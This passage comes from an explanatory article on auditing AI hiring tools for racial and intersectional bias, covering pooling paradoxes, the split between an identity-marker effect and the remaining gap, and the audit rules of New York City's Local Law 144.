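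Pooling results across jobs hides racial gaps that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 80% of Black applicants for the warehouse and 40% for finance, and 60% of white applicants for both. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, the pooled rates are both 60%, although the impact ratio in finance is 0.67. Pooling can also create a gap that no individual job has, as it did across departments in Berkeley's graduate admissions.

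Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, so the study probably missed some positions with adverse impact. Its main results also compare whole racial groups, without separating Black women from Black men.

Because one company screened for so many employers, the data also show how decisions accumulate. Among people who applied to ten positions, the program rejected 4% from all ten, more than if the decisions were independent. An identity probe of one decision can't reveal this kind of harm. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an experiment in which researchers had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and the share of applicants rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce.

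### Why a probe and outcome data can disagree

The pymetrics programs scored applicants only on how they played the games. Changing the names on the applications would therefore have produced a flip rate of zero, yet many positions had adverse impact. The disparity came from differences in how members of different groups played and in how the programs scored that play.

The relationship between the two kinds of evidence can be written out. Let f(x, a) be the decision on application x with identity marker a. Group A's applications carry marker a, and group B's carry marker b. The gap in real outcomes is

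average over A of f(x, a) − average over B of f(x, b)

Adding and subtracting the average over A of f(x, b) splits this gap into two parts:

effect of the marker = average over A of [f(x, a) − f(x, b)]

remaining gap = average over A of f(x, b) − average over B of f(x, b)

Outcome data show the total gap between group A and another group, but not the two parts that add up to it. One part is the effect of the identity marker itself, which an identity probe can measure as a paired difference on group A's real applications. The other part comes from all the other differences between the two groups' applications.

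Suppose a screening program passes 48% of Black applicants and 58% of white applicants, a gap of −10 points. The tester replaces the markers on the Black applicants' files with white ones, and their pass rate rises to 51%. The marker accounts for −3 points of the gap and the rest of the files for −7. If the rate had fallen to 45%, the program would favour Black markers by 3 points, but the rest of the files would account for −13. Software can therefore favour a Black name on an identical résumé and still reject Black applicants at a higher rate than white ones, so the results of Karvonen and Marks don't contradict those of Bommasani and colleagues, even apart from the difference between language models and games.

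The split can change if the tester starts from group B's files instead, because a marker may matter more for some applications than for others. The calculation also can't show whether the remaining gap is fair. The gap might reflect relevant experience or a preference for a hobby unrelated to the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well the applicants would have performed, so they could not separate these possibilities. In the Stanford HAI article, they write that the system discriminated against Black and Asian applicants. They are more careful in their paper, where they note that adverse impact can prompt an investigation without proving that an employer broke the law.

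A probe can isolate the marker's effect because the tester assigns the marker independently of everything else in the file. It can also run before anyone uses the software and include as many profiles from a small group as the tester wants. But a template contains only the experience, schooling and wording that the tester wrote, so it misses disparities that come from differences in real applicants' files. The 2026 *PNAS* study of AI-written résumés found that stated gender and wording separately affected scores in the same system.

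A company with access to its own applications can measure both parts by recording the real decisions and then rerunning the software with the markers changed. Doing this with a language model that reads résumés would also provide a realistic sample of templates. Names are easy to replace, but affiliations and phrasing that suggest the same identity would remain and count towards the second part.

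### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires audits of hiring software to compare selection rates for combinations of sex and race as well as for each attribute alone. The trial judge in *DeGraffenreid* refused to consider the combined comparison. Suppose a tool selects 70% of white women and Black men but 50% of white men and Black women. If the four groups are equally large, the selection rates for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants are all 60%, so every single-attribute impact ratio is 1. The combined ratio for Black women is 50 / 70, or 0.71.

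An audit of this kind doesn't change anyone's name or pronouns, so it can't show why the rates differ. A low ratio could come from the software's reaction to identity markers, from other parts of the applications, or from differences in who applied. A good ratio doesn't rule out a reaction to markers, because the other factors may offset it.

The pooling problem can also arise under the law. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance describes a vendor that gives an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge it all. If a second employer of equal size had the opposite pattern, with 70% of Black women and 50% of Black men selected, and likewise for white applicants, the pooled rate would be 60% in every cell. Employers also have discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, which weakens enforcement.

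Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact separately for each position. Splitting each position's applicants by both sex and race would leave few people in each group. The pymetrics data contain roughly 90 applications per position from people who reported that they were Black, or about 45 from Black women if the sexes were equally represented. At a selection rate near 50%, the standard error for 45 applicants is about 7.5 percentage points. If the most selected group had a rate of 60%, Black women would fall below the four-fifths threshold at any rate under 48%. That 12-point difference is only 1.6 standard errors, so an audit would usually miss a disparity of that size at a single position. If the software reads identity markers, a tester could submit thousands of paired applications for the same position, with one in each pair marked as coming from a Black woman, and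 precisely measure the part of the gap that those markers cause.
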